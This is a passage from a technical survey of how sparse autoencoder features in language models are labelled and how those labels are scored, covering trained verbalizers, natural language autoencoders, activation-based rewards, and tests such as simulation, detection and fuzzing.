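Training can make this much more reliable. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, add the feature's direction to the activity of a Gemma 3 model at several positions in a fixed prompt:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, \bar{n}\, \frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert}$$

Here h is the activity at one position, n̄ its average length over the positions, d_i the decoder direction, and α the strength, usually 0.2. The method freezes the model up to the layer where the direction is added and trains the later layers to write the feature's explanation as a short phrase. The training data are up to 48,000 explanations from Neuronpedia that a judge model has filtered for quality.

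A judge model then compared these phrases with Neuronpedia's explanations for features outside the training set. Phrases from the best version, based on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, matched 52% of the explanations, or 56% under a stricter quality filter. Without training, the same model matched 1–3%. Training on 1,500 examples was enough to reach 36%. The strength α mattered far less than in the 2024 experiments. Agreement was between 50% and 54% for any α between 0.1 and 1, but dropped to 19% at 0.01.

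Agreement varied widely with model size and layer depth. With 12,000 training examples, it was 48% for layer 16 of the largest model but 25% for layer 53, perhaps because fewer layers remained to process the direction. In the smallest model, it never exceeded 20% on the main test set. Without further training, the trained model could also explain features from another SAE for the same layer, and its explanations agreed with 64% of that SAE's filtered explanations. This could save much work, because the usual method requires collecting activations again for every new SAE.

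These percentages measure agreement with Neuronpedia's explanations, which may be wrong. For a feature whose strongest token is consistently "forever", Neuronpedia had "lasting, enduring, eternal states", and the trained model wrote "forever". The trained model was closer to the evidence, but a judge could count the difference against it. The model can also learn errors from the training explanations, and repeating them would then raise its agreement score. The test sets contain only features whose Neuronpedia explanations passed the filter, so the percentages don't show how well the method works on features that are hard to explain.

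The model seems to use the direction itself. When Meng and colleagues added two directions at once, one explained as "love and enthusiasm" and the other as "coffee and its contexts", the model wrote "love of coffee". These are selected examples, so they show that this can happen, but not how often.

### Labelling with natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids the dependence on reference explanations of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The verbalizer turns an activation vector h into a text z, and the reconstructor turns z back into a vector. Training minimises the average error:

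$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\, \lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

Like an SAE, an NLA compresses and rebuilds activations, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes it as using ordinary English in place of the learned dictionary. The researchers first train both copies, the verbalizer and the reconstructor (AR), on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, because otherwise the verbalizer writes nonsense. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for writing text that lets the reconstructor recover the vector. The finished NLAs accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

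Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the directions of single SAE features to a verbalizer trained only on whole activation vectors, which combine many features. They got what they call "passable explanations" for some features, and some of these explanations matched the texts that activate the feature most. They ran no formal test, so there is no score to compare with the other methods, and they write that they don't know why the method sometimes works.

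The best-known failure of NLAs is confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an NLA can get the theme of a text right but the details wrong, for instance by naming a particular king when the text mentions only the dynasty. When an NLA explains an ordinary activation vector, a reader can check such details against the text that produced the vector. A feature's direction has no single source text, so the reader would have to go back to the activating excerpts that the method was meant to make unnecessary.

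Lin and Chanin also tried to score existing explanations with an NLA. They fed an explanation to the reconstructor and compared the resulting vector with the feature's direction, but the scores were almost always very bad. Comparing the explanation with the verbalizer's text worked somewhat better, though this measures only whether two explanations agree.

### Using measured activations as the reward

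In *SAEVerbalizer*, the explainer learns to imitate existing explanations, whether or not they are accurate. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, start in a similar way, training a model to reproduce Neuronpedia's explanations from the directions, but then let the feature's real activations correct it:

1. The explainer writes six candidate explanations of a feature it has not seen before.
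2. Another model writes four short texts to fit each candidate.
3. The researchers run the texts through the original model. A candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its four texts produces.
4. The candidate with the highest score becomes the preferred answer. The rejected answer is the best of those that score at least 15% lower.
5. The explainer trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

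If the six scores were 40, 38, 33, 20, 5 and 0, the preferred candidate would be the one with 40 and the rejected candidate the one with 33, because 38 is too close to 40 to count as worse. Choosing 33 rather than 0 makes the pair harder to tell apart, so the explainer has to learn finer distinctions. He and colleagues run the process twice, using the improved explainer to write the second set of candidates.

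They tested the result on 300 new features per layer, using the input and output tests of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, plus a third test called generative accuracy. In this third test, a model writes ten sentences to fit the explanation, and the score is the share of sentences that activate the feature to at least half its highest recorded activation. The table shows the scores, in per cent, for two of the six layers tested.

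| Source of the explanations | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15: generative | Input | Output | Gemma 2 27B, layer 22: generative | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-4o mini | 33.9 | 49.0 | 69.3 | 16.2 | 38.3 | 33.0 |
| Neuronpedia, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7 | 61.3 | 71.7 | 18.8 | 42.0 | 39.3 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | 54.5 | 63.3 | 70.0 | 18.6 | 46.7 | 40.0 |
| SAEExplainer | 58.4 | 68.0 | 76.0 | 26.6 | 51.0 | 38.3 |

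SAEExplainer learned from GPT-4o mini's explanations, but its own explanations scored higher on every test and usually beat those of the stronger explainers too. In layer 22 of Gemma 2 27B, however, every output score was close to the 33% expected from guessing, so none of the explanations described much of how those features affect the output.

Two of the features show what the activation reward can correct. Neuronpedia's explanation of one, in layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", but a sentence about HTML written to fit this did not activate the feature. SAEExplainer's explanation was the Dart programming language and parts of its libraries, and a sentence about these activated the feature at 135.5, compared with a maximum of 80.6 in Neuronpedia's records. GPT-5 had explained the other feature, in layer 15 of Llama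 3.1 8B, as third-person verbs ending in "-s", but a sentence written to fit this did not activate it either. SAEExplainer described the feature as film titles that include the word "Hates", and a sentence listing invented titles of this kind activated it at 12.4, compared with a recorded maximum of 3.0.

Both old explanations were clearly too broad, but a single strong activation doesn't show that the new ones are exact. The "Hates" explanation also mentions "provocative or humorous themes", and the feature might fire just as strongly on a solemn title, or on "Hates" outside a title. The reward can't rule this out, because it uses only the strongest activation and doesn't penalize an explanation that is too narrow. He and colleagues found a related problem when they raised the number of candidates per feature from two to ten. Generative accuracy went up, but the output score went down. They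 conclude that selecting for the highest activation narrows the meaning of the explanations.

Generative accuracy also resembles the training reward, so some improvement on it is unsurprising. In a more independent test, three human annotators read explanations of 50 features and chose which of two similar texts activated each feature. They averaged 43.7 correct answers with SAEExplainer's explanations, 40.7 with Claude's, 37.3 with GPT-5's and 31 with Neuronpedia's default ones. Guessing would average 25.

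### Explaining both ends and the connection

None of these methods separates causes from effects in the finished explanation. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent, a language model that chooses its own next steps, to write three explanations of each feature, covering what activates it, what it promotes, and how the two are connected. In their example, a feature fires on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely". Its functional explanation, which connects the two, is that text about cats makes the model more likely to use affectionate language.

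The agent collects activating examples, amplifies the feature in those contexts, and records which output tokens rise or fall. It then scores the three explanations and revises the ones that fail, for up to ten rounds. The input score combines the share A of fitting prompts that activate the feature with the share B of near misses that leave it silent:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{2AB}{A + B}$$

With A = 0.9 and B = 0.5, this gives 0.64, slightly below the average of 0.7, so an explanation can't fully make up for loose boundaries by covering more cases. The output score rises when an explanation covers tokens that the feature promotes and falls when it covers tokens that the feature suppresses. A judge model gives the functional explanation 1 to 5 points.

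On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, the agent's input score was 91%, against 78% for SAGE, an earlier agent that explains only what activates a feature. The newer agent's output score was 67%, against 28% for TokenChange, but it used about 758,000 tokens per feature, more than 150 times as many as TokenChange. It is also given its scores while it revises and keeps the explanation from the best round, whereas TokenChange produces a single description. In a run of 250 features, the agent's average output score rose from 33% to 70% with revision, so most of its advantage over TokenChange probably comes from revising.

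The agent can also search for tokens that activate a feature without using a corpus, by inserting nearly every token in the vocabulary into a short template. One feature did not activate on any of 255,994 tokens when each was alone after the opening marker. When the agent put "Despite" before them, 39 activated it, including "flawless" and "manageable". Testing a single feature this way takes about an eighth of the processing needed for Neuronpedia's corpus. Explanations that started from such probes had a slightly lower final input score, 89% against 91%.

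The functional explanations depend most on a judge's opinion, so Liu and colleagues had two researchers with SAE experience rate 40 of them without seeing the judge's scores. The judge agreed with the first researcher on whether an explanation was good enough in 38 cases, and with the second in 37. The rank correlations between their ratings and the judge's scores were 0.81 and 0.78. This suggests that the judge is a fair substitute for an expert when assessing whether a connection is plausible, though a plausible connection can still be wrong.

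Liu and colleagues classified 215 features that had good explanations of both their causes and their effects. Only 29% had the same meaning in both. In 64%, the meaning shifted. For example, one feature fires on "tourism" and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. They found no connection in the remaining 7%, including a feature that fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". These percentages are rough, because the two researchers chose the same category for only 70% of the 40 features they both rated. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, using looser categories, found similar descriptions of causes and effects for 41% of their features. In both samples, a description of only the causes or only the effects would usually have been incomplete.

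## Scoring an explanation against the feature's activations

An explanation of what activates a feature is good if a reader who has never seen the feature can use it to predict when the feature will fire. In automated scoring, the scorer makes this prediction instead of a reader. EleutherAI treats the explanation as a classifier that sorts texts by whether they activate the feature. The classifier can fail by including texts that don't activate the feature or by leaving out texts that do.

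A score depends on the scorer as well as the explanation. EleutherAI found that scorers of different sizes gave the same explanations different scores, although the scores were correlated. Two explanations can therefore be compared fairly only if the scorer, the test and the mix of texts are the same.

### Simulation

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation in 2023 to score their explanations of neurons. The scorer predicts the activation at every token of a text, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations a and the predictions p:

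$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(p_t - \bar{p})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_t (p_t - \bar{p})^2}}$$

Here t runs over the tokens, and ā and p̄ are the averages. The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real values, and around 0 if the two are unrelated.

Suppose that a text has six tokens with real activations 0, 0, 8, 0, 4, 0, and that the scorer predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0. The averages are 2 and 1.67. The top of the fraction comes to 60, and the two sums under the root are 56 and 83.3, so r = 60/√(56 × 83.3), or about 0.88. This is a high score for a prediction that missed one of the two active tokens. Other predictions for the same text would score as follows:

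| Predicted activations | What is wrong with them | r |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 | One active token missed | 0.88 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | One active token missed, the other far too weak | 0.88 |
| 0, 0, 10, 0, 10, 0 | Both active tokens found, but with equal strength | 0.93 |
| 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 10 | One active token missed, one silent token marked | 0.46 |

Dividing every prediction by ten doesn't change the score, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Getting the relative strengths wrong lowers the score only a little, while a single false positive nearly halves it. When most activations are zero, the score depends mainly on finding the right tokens. Paulo and colleagues similarly argue that, for SAE features in general, predicting a feature's average nonzero value wherever it fires and zero everywhere else could capture most of the variation in its activations.

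OpenAI reported scores of at least 0.8 for the explanations of over 1,000 GPT-2 neurons, only about 0.3% of the total. At a correlation of 0.8, the predictions account for 64% of the variance in the activations on the test texts.

The choice of test texts also affected the scores. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*, a summary written for a class, that neurons fire rarely, so random text may contain few activations to predict. The OpenAI team therefore also tested each explanation on a mixture of random texts and the texts that activated the neuron most strongly. Scores on this mixture were higher, but neurons in layer 10 still averaged only 0.147. The team then searched the same layer for directions that were easier to explain, by repeatedly explaining a direction and adjusting it to raise the score. These directions averaged 0.718. Some of the improvement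 was inevitable because the search optimised the score directly, but the result was early evidence that the low scores were partly due to the neurons themselves.

Bills and colleagues had a second, more demanding test, called ablation scoring. They replaced a neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured the change in the model's output:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{sim}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}$$

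D_sim is the average difference between the model's normal next-token probabilities and those it gives when simulated activations replace the neuron's real ones. D_mean is the same difference when the neuron's average activation replaces every real one. If D_sim were 0.02 and D_mean 0.05, the score would be 1 − 0.02/0.05 = 0.6. Because this test takes much more computing, the team mostly used the correlation, which they found a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred the explanations with higher scores, since an explanation might have helped GPT-4 predict activations in a way that no human reader could follow.

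Simulation tends to score broad explanations too highly. For EleutherAI's feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", a scorer given only "the word 'stop'" can mark every "stop" and still get a high correlation, because the feature fires in most of the test texts. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter standard to the GPT-2 explanations, requiring each neuron to fire on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others. Even the highest-confidence explanations had high error rates.

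The other drawback is that scoring uses many tokens. If the scorer writes out its predictions token by token, testing one feature on 100 excerpts takes about 497,000 input tokens and 47,000 output tokens. Another version gets the predictions for a whole text at once from the scorer's probabilities and needs about 105,000 input tokens, but the companies that sell access to the best closed models don't provide those probabilities.

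### Detection

In detection, the scorer only has to pick out the excerpts that activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues show it five shuffled excerpts at a time, with no tokens marked, and it returns a list of ones and zeros. Each excerpt is equally likely to be an activating one, regardless of the other four, so the scorer can't work by elimination. The answers for 100 excerpts take only 240 output tokens, which makes it practical to include text that doesn't activate the feature and excerpts from the whole range of activation.

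In an invented example, a feature fires on words for pitches in baseball reports, such as "fastball" and "slider", and its explanation is "words for a pitcher's throw in baseball". The test has ten excerpts that activate the feature and ten random ones that don't. The scorer picks nine of the activating excerpts and none of the others.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all excerpts that the scorer judges correctly | 19/20 = 0.95 |
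| Precision | Share of the picked excerpts that activate the feature | 9/9 = 1 |
| Recall | Share of the activating excerpts that the scorer picks | 9/10 = 0.9 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 1.8/1.9 ≈ 0.95 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and the share of silent excerpts left unpicked | (0.9 + 1)/2 = 0.95 |
| AUC | Chance that a random activating excerpt gets a higher rating than a random silent one, with ties counting half | 0.95 |

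AUC, the area under the curve, is most useful when the scorer rates each excerpt on a scale, for instance by its probability of answering "yes". With ten excerpts of each kind, there are 100 pairs of one activating and one silent excerpt. In the example, the nine picked excerpts rank higher in all 90 of their pairs, and the missed one ties in its ten. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is 0.95. Suppose the scorer gives probabilities instead, and the missed excerpt gets 0.3. If two silent excerpts get 0.4 and the other eight get less than 0.3, only two pairs are in the wrong order, and the AUC rises to 0.98.

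The measures nearly coincide here, but they can differ widely. If the scorer picked all 20 excerpts, accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUC would all be 0.5, but F1 would be 0.67, so an F1 of 0.67 can mean that the explanation gave no help. Accuracy has the same weakness when the groups differ in size. EleutherAI's 2024 detection test used 50 activating and 20 silent excerpts per feature, so picking every excerpt would have given an accuracy of 0.71. Balanced accuracy, which EleutherAI reported, would still have been 0.5.

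Precision also depends on the share of excerpts that activate the feature, so a test with equal numbers of activating and silent excerpts can give a much higher precision than ordinary text would. Suppose the baseball feature fires in one excerpt out of 1,000, and the scorer wrongly picks 1% of silent excerpts. Among 100,000 ordinary excerpts, it would find 90 of the 100 that activate the feature but also pick 999 silent ones, for a precision of about 8%. In a test with ten silent excerpts, the scorer would wrongly pick none of them about nine times out of ten. With 100 silent excerpts, this would still happen more than a third of the time.

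Random excerpts that don't activate the feature are also too easy to rule out, since few of them mention baseball. The explanation "baseball" might score 0.95 as well, unless the test includes baseball excerpts that don't activate the feature, such as a report about batting.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing tests whether an explanation identifies the right tokens. The scorer sees excerpts in which delimiters mark some of the tokens, and has to decide whether every marked token fits the explanation. In EleutherAI's version, all the excerpts activate the feature, with seven from each tenth of its activation range. Five of the seven have the marks on the tokens that really activated the feature. In the other two, a program puts the marks on randomly chosen silent tokens, using the average number of marked tokens per excerpt. For the invented baseball feature, a correct and an incorrect excerpt might look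 like this:

```
The rookie threw a <<slider>> and the umpire called it low
The rookie threw a slider and the <<umpire>> called it low
```

With the explanation "words for a pitcher's throw in baseball", the scorer should accept the first line and reject the second. The explanation "baseball" is too broad to rule out "umpire". Detection can't reveal this difference because the two lines are identical without the marks.

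An explanation can also fit the tokens but describe their context badly. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B that fires on "is" in sentences such as "this is technically correct syntax". Its explanation was about verbs that link a subject to further information, "often in a formal or descriptive tone". The explanation scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. When "is" was marked, the scorer could easily identify it as a linking verb. Without the marks, the scorer rejected sentences that activated the feature and picked ones that did not, including one with the words "is better in the long run". Almost any passage of English contains a linking verb, so the explanation gave the scorer little help in picking out the passages that activate the feature.

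Randomly placed marks can make fuzzing too easy. Another feature in the same layer fires on parts of web addresses, and its explanation scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer only had to tell marked links from marked words that weren't links. In simulation, it had to predict which parts of each link activated the feature, but the explanation didn't specify which parts.

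But the scorer may fail even on easy cases. When EleutherAI inspected its results in 2024, fuzzing and detection mostly agreed on correctly marked excerpts, but the scorer recognised almost none of the incorrectly marked ones. EleutherAI suspected the task was too hard for the model. A scorer that accepted all 70 excerpts would judge 50 of them correctly, so accuracy alone would not reveal the problem.

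### Embedding and surprisal scoring

Paulo and colleagues also tried two methods that don't ask a model any questions. For embedding scoring, they use an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that texts with related meanings get similar vectors. The explanation serves as a search query, and the excerpts are the documents to search. With q as the vector of the query and v as the vector of an excerpt, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

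$$\text{similarity} = \frac{q \cdot v}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The score is the AUC of these similarities, so it is high if activating excerpts are usually more similar to the explanation than non-activating ones. The model had 400 million parameters, and a model with 7 billion did not score significantly better.

Surprisal scoring is based on the idea that a correct explanation should make activating text easier to predict. A language model computes the probability of an excerpt x twice, once after the explanation z and once after a fixed substitute z₀, "Various unrelated sentences". The explanation's information value for that excerpt is

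$$g(x) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid z_0)$$

If the explanation of the invented baseball feature raised the log probability of a match report from −70 to −64, g would be 6. For a recipe, g might be slightly negative. The score is again an AUC, but based on g.

Both methods work best when a feature has a recognisable topic. One feature fires on "plus", both in "plus installation and construction costs" and in "Plus interviews". Its explanation, about conjunctions and additional information, scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding, because the sentences share no topic with the explanation. Another feature's explanation, about verbs, prepositions and adverbs that indicate movement or connect clauses, scored 0.74 on embedding, since most activating sentences mentioned motion, but only 0.04 on simulation. In one text, the scorer predicted activations on "waited" and on the wrong "to",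 and missed the real ones in "to close down".

### How closely the tests agree

Paulo and colleagues scored the same 800 explanations with all five tests. They also had people rate 81 explanations on about 700 excerpts, on a scale from 1 (the explanation is unrelated to the text) to 4 (it describes the activation of the tokens). The table gives rank correlations, which measure how similarly two tests order the explanations. The costs are for 100 excerpts per feature.

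| Test | Input tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | – | – |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | – | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | 4,000 | $50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | – | – | 0.15 | 0.34 |

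The costs are for Llama 3.1 70B, except for embedding, which uses the small model. The paper gives only one human correlation for simulation, without specifying which version of simulation it is for.

Fuzzing agrees best with simulation because both depend on finding the right tokens. Embedding and surprisal depend on the excerpt as a whole, and their scores have a correlation of 0.79. Detection falls between these two groups, with a correlation of 0.73 with fuzzing and 0.71 with embedding. A test that correlates weakly with simulation is therefore not necessarily bad, since the test may measure something that simulation leaves out.

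Some of the disagreement also comes from the scorer. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Llama to simulate 100 features, the correlation of simulation scores with fuzzing scores rose from 0.69 to 0.75, and with detection scores from 0.31 to 0.38. Claude also gave higher simulation scores on average, while the two models gave similar scores on detection and fuzzing.

The human ratings favour fuzzing, possibly in part because of the rating scale. The highest grade is for explanations that describe the activation of the tokens, which is close to what fuzzing tests. The raters also judged how well an explanation fitted one excerpt at a time, so the scale didn't directly penalise explanations that would also fit plenty of text on which the feature doesn't activate.

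Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one test. Embedding is cheap enough to use first, to filter out the clearly bad explanations. Detection can then test whether an explanation has the right contexts, and fuzzing whether it has the right tokens. Even these two can be expensive. EleutherAI's low estimate for scoring with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was for only five excerpts per feature. At 100 excerpts, detection with the same model costs about $55,000 per million features, 16 times as much as writing the explanations.

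### Choosing among candidates by fidelity

A score can also help produce a better explanation. Researchers can generate several candidates and keep the one with the best score, since an explainer will often write something different when it sees different excerpts or answers again. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) do this in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, using a measure they call fidelity. Their SAE takes embeddings of whole texts, such as restaurant reviews, instead of a language model's internal activity at each token, so each feature has one activation per text. They look for features that predict an outcome, such as a review's star rating, and treat each feature's explanation as a hypothesis about what predicts that outcome.

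Their formal definition gives the error of an explanation, so a lower number means higher fidelity:

$$\delta = \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z} = 0], \Pr[Z = 0])}$$

Z is 1 if the feature fires on a text, and Ẑ is 1 if the text contains the concept in the explanation. Because the score uses the lower of precision and recall, high recall can't make up for an explanation that is too broad, and high precision can't make up for one that is too narrow. The denominator is close to 1 for most features, because most texts neither activate the feature nor contain the concept.

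The definition is useful because it limits how much predictive value an explanation can lose. Let Y be an outcome between 0 and 1, such as whether a reader clicks on a headline. S(Z) is the difference in the average of Y between texts where the feature fires and texts where it doesn't, ignoring the sign, and S(Ẑ) is the same for the concept. Movva and colleagues prove that

$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \le \delta$$

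Suppose a feature fires on 4.5% of headlines, the concept is present in 4%, precision is 0.9 and recall is 0.8. Then δ is 0.2/0.955, or about 0.21. If the click rate is 30 percentage points higher for headlines that activate the feature than for the rest, the click rates of headlines with and without the concept must differ by at least 9 points. This is a weak guarantee for a fairly good explanation, but it strengthens as precision and recall approach 1.

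In practice, Movva and colleagues use a simpler measure:

1. GPT-4o usually sees ten texts from the top tenth of the feature's nonzero activations and ten from the bottom tenth. It writes a concept that is present in the strong texts and absent from the weak ones.
2. It does this three times with different samples, which gives three candidates.
3. For each candidate, GPT-4o mini reads 100 strongly and 100 weakly activating texts and notes whether each one contains the concept.
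4. The candidate with the highest F1 becomes the explanation.

The 100 negative texts still activate the feature, but only weakly. The F1 score therefore measures how well an explanation separates strong activations from weak ones, not how well it predicts whether the feature fires at all. An explanation that correctly covered the weak activations too would score lower as a result.

To test whether the choice of candidate matters, they took the 20 features that best predicted ratings in a set of Yelp restaurant reviews and generated ten candidate explanations for each. The median F1 was 0.79 for the best candidates and 0.53 for the worst. Marking every text as positive would give 0.67, so the typical worst candidate scored lower than using no explanation. On 10,000 new reviews, the best candidates together accounted for 76% of the variance in ratings, and the worst for 61%. Individually,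 the best candidate predicted ratings better than the worst for 17 of the 20 features. For one feature, the best candidate, about billing disputes and refunds, accounted for 10% of the variance by itself, while the worst, about the restaurant's attempts to respond to a problem or complaint, accounted for 0.3%.

These results compare the extremes of ten candidates, and the gain from choosing among three is smaller. On 100 Yelp features, choosing among three raised F1 by 0.04 over using a single candidate, and choosing among five added only another 0.01. On US Congress speeches, the researchers used only the first explanation for each of 20 features. Fourteen of these explanations were significant predictors of the speaker's party, compared with 15 when there were three candidates, and overall accuracy was the same. The cost fell from $1.29 to $0.15. Choosing by fidelity seems most worthwhile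 when the candidates vary a lot or when each explanation matters individually.

The winning F1 is also likely to be a little too high, because some candidates do well partly by luck on the 200 texts and picking the highest score favours them. A fair estimate of the chosen explanation's fidelity requires scoring it on another set of texts.

Movva and colleagues used the same measure to adjust the explainer's prompt. Showing a sorted list of texts with their activations, instead of separate strong and weak groups, lowered F1 by 0.06. Using 10 examples instead of 20 lowered F1 by 0.03, and using 50 made no difference. These differences are as large as the gain from generating extra candidates, and a better prompt requires no extra scoring.

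### The automated score in SAEBench

Researchers who design SAEs also use these tests to compare SAEs. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) include an automated interpretability score among eight measures of SAE quality, which they apply to more than 200 SAEs. The score comes from a small version of the detection test. For each of 1,000 features, GPT-4o mini gets an explanation and 14 texts in random order, and predicts which texts activate the feature. Two of the texts are the ones that activate it most strongly, two are sampled so that texts with higher activations are more likely to be chosen, and ten are random. The score is the accuracy of the predictions. The test takes about nine minutes for an SAE with 16,000 features.

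The feature will nearly always be inactive on ten of the 14 texts, so a scorer that picked nothing would have an accuracy of about 10/14, or 0.71. A score of 0.8 is therefore closer to this uninformative baseline than to a perfect score. An explanation that led the scorer to pick two of the four activating texts and no others would score 12/14, or 0.86, even though its recall would be only 0.5 and its balanced accuracy 0.75. Because the activating texts mostly have strong activations, the score also shows little about how well an explanation covers weak ones.

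Karvonen and colleagues found that the score generally rose as SAEs grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, and that SAEs with fewer active features per token often did better. But they note that automated scores of this kind have often failed to distinguish SAE designs. The narrow range between 0.71 and 1 may make small differences harder to see. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still reports such a score, alongside other measures, for SAEs trained on different amounts of data.

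Paulo and Belrose object to ranking SAEs by their average explanation score, because a low average could come from either poor features or poor explanations of them.

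## Explanations that are too broad, and how they are revised

An explanation can score well on detection and still fit far more text than its feature responds to. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe such explanations as having good recall but poor precision, and warn that they create an "illusion" of interpretability. Their example is a "don't stop" feature, for which an explanation that covers every "stop" scores highly. They say the problem gets worse as SAEs grow, because features become rarer and more specific.

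### Why random silent texts favour broad explanations

Random silent texts are rarely about the feature's subject, so a scorer can rule them out even with a vague explanation. Suppose the invented baseball feature, which fires on words for pitches, is active in one text out of 1,000, and five texts in 1,000 mention baseball, including the one that activates the feature. A scorer that follows the explanation "baseball" finds every activating text. It also wrongly picks every silent text that mentions baseball, but these make up only 0.4% of silent texts, so a random sample of 100 silent texts will usually contain none.

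With the narrower explanation, "words for a pitcher's throw in baseball", the scorer makes no wrong picks, but suppose it misses a tenth of the activating texts because it doesn't recognise some of the words. The scores below are balanced accuracies.

| Explanation | Score with random silent texts | Score with silent texts about baseball | Precision in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "baseball" | 0.998 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
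| "words for a pitcher's throw in baseball" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |

The broader explanation gets the higher score on random texts, even though in ordinary use the feature is inactive on four out of five texts that fit it. Researchers call this recall bias. Anyone who generates several candidate explanations and keeps the highest-scoring one will therefore tend to keep a broad one.

Gao and colleagues found that measuring precision with GPT-4 as the scorer was extremely expensive, so as a first step they replaced English explanations with token patterns, using a method called Neuron to Graph. They take a text that activates the feature and find the shortest ending that still produces at least half of the original activation. Then they replace each token in that ending with padding, one at a time, and put a wildcard wherever the feature still fires. For the "stop" feature, "Please don't stop"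 might shrink to "don't stop", with no wildcard because the feature doesn't fire without "don't".

A program can search any amount of text for a token pattern, so measuring both precision and recall takes little compute. In one published example, the pattern has a precision of 0.97 but a recall of 0.56, and in another both are about 0.05. Token patterns can't describe a topic or a tone, and Gao and colleagues left the precision of English explanations for later work.

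### Near misses

One remedy is to fill the test with near misses, texts that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, find them by searching for sentences similar to the activating ones. For the baseball feature, a search starting from "The rookie threw a slider" might return "The rookie stole second base". If the feature doesn't activate on that sentence, the scorer can reject it only if the explanation mentions pitches. Ma and colleagues report that this stricter test exposed biases in existing methods, whose explanations tended to be too broad and to overlook second meanings.

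They also changed explanations from a single phrase to a set of components. This could help, for example, with the feature that fires on "buffer", "Buffy" and "Buffon", whose explanation described the idea of separation and then added a few odd words. If "separation or protection" and "words containing 'buff'" were separate components, each could be tested against its own counterexamples, and a reviser could delete the first and keep the second.

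The revisions form a tree. One explanation can branch into several revised versions, and each of those can branch again, so a bad revision doesn't affect the versions on other branches. Ma and colleagues found that both the component format and the tree-based revision improved the explanations.

Scoring an explanation against near misses makes a broad explanation look worse than it is. In the baseball example, "baseball" scores 0.5 against near misses, the same as an explanation with no information, even though it narrows 1,000 texts down to five. A near-miss score is therefore best read alongside a score on random texts.

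Searching by similarity can also return the wrong kind of text. Sentences close in meaning to "don't stop the music" may be about songs and dancing without containing "stop", so they don't help rule out the explanation "the word 'stop'". In 2024, EleutherAI instead used texts that activate neighbouring features. If one of these features fires on "stop" in other phrases, its texts are the counterexamples needed. Another option is to have a language model write the counterexamples, as Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) do in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* for features that supposedly represent reasoning.

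Filtering explanations by their wording takes less work but catches fewer that are too broad. Meng and colleagues, who needed clean explanations to train on, told their judge model to be conservative about broad lists and vague explanations such as "things", "terms" and "context words". "Baseball" would pass such a filter because its wording doesn't show that the feature is narrower.

### Several descriptions for one feature

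Some explanations are broad because the explainer had to cover unrelated patterns with one phrase. The method of Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), sorts the activating texts first and describes each group separately:

1. Collect 1,000 excerpts of 512 tokens, spread over the top 1% of the feature's average activations.
2. Turn each excerpt into an embedding and divide the embeddings into five clusters.
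3. Show a language model the 20 strongest excerpts in each cluster, with the most active tokens in brackets, and ask what they have in common.

Each feature ends up with five descriptions. The feature probably has one meaning if they are all much alike, and may have several if they differ. In GPT-2 XL, one neuron that earlier researchers had labelled "possibly monosemantic" responded to a wide range of concepts.

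To score a description, a language model writes ten texts that fit it, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on those texts and on 1,000 random ones. The score is the AUC, which here is the chance that a written text activates the feature more than a random one does. Descriptions that are too broad tend to score lower. If a feature activates on mentions of a pitch, for example, texts written to fit "baseball" will often fail to activate it because they don't mention one.

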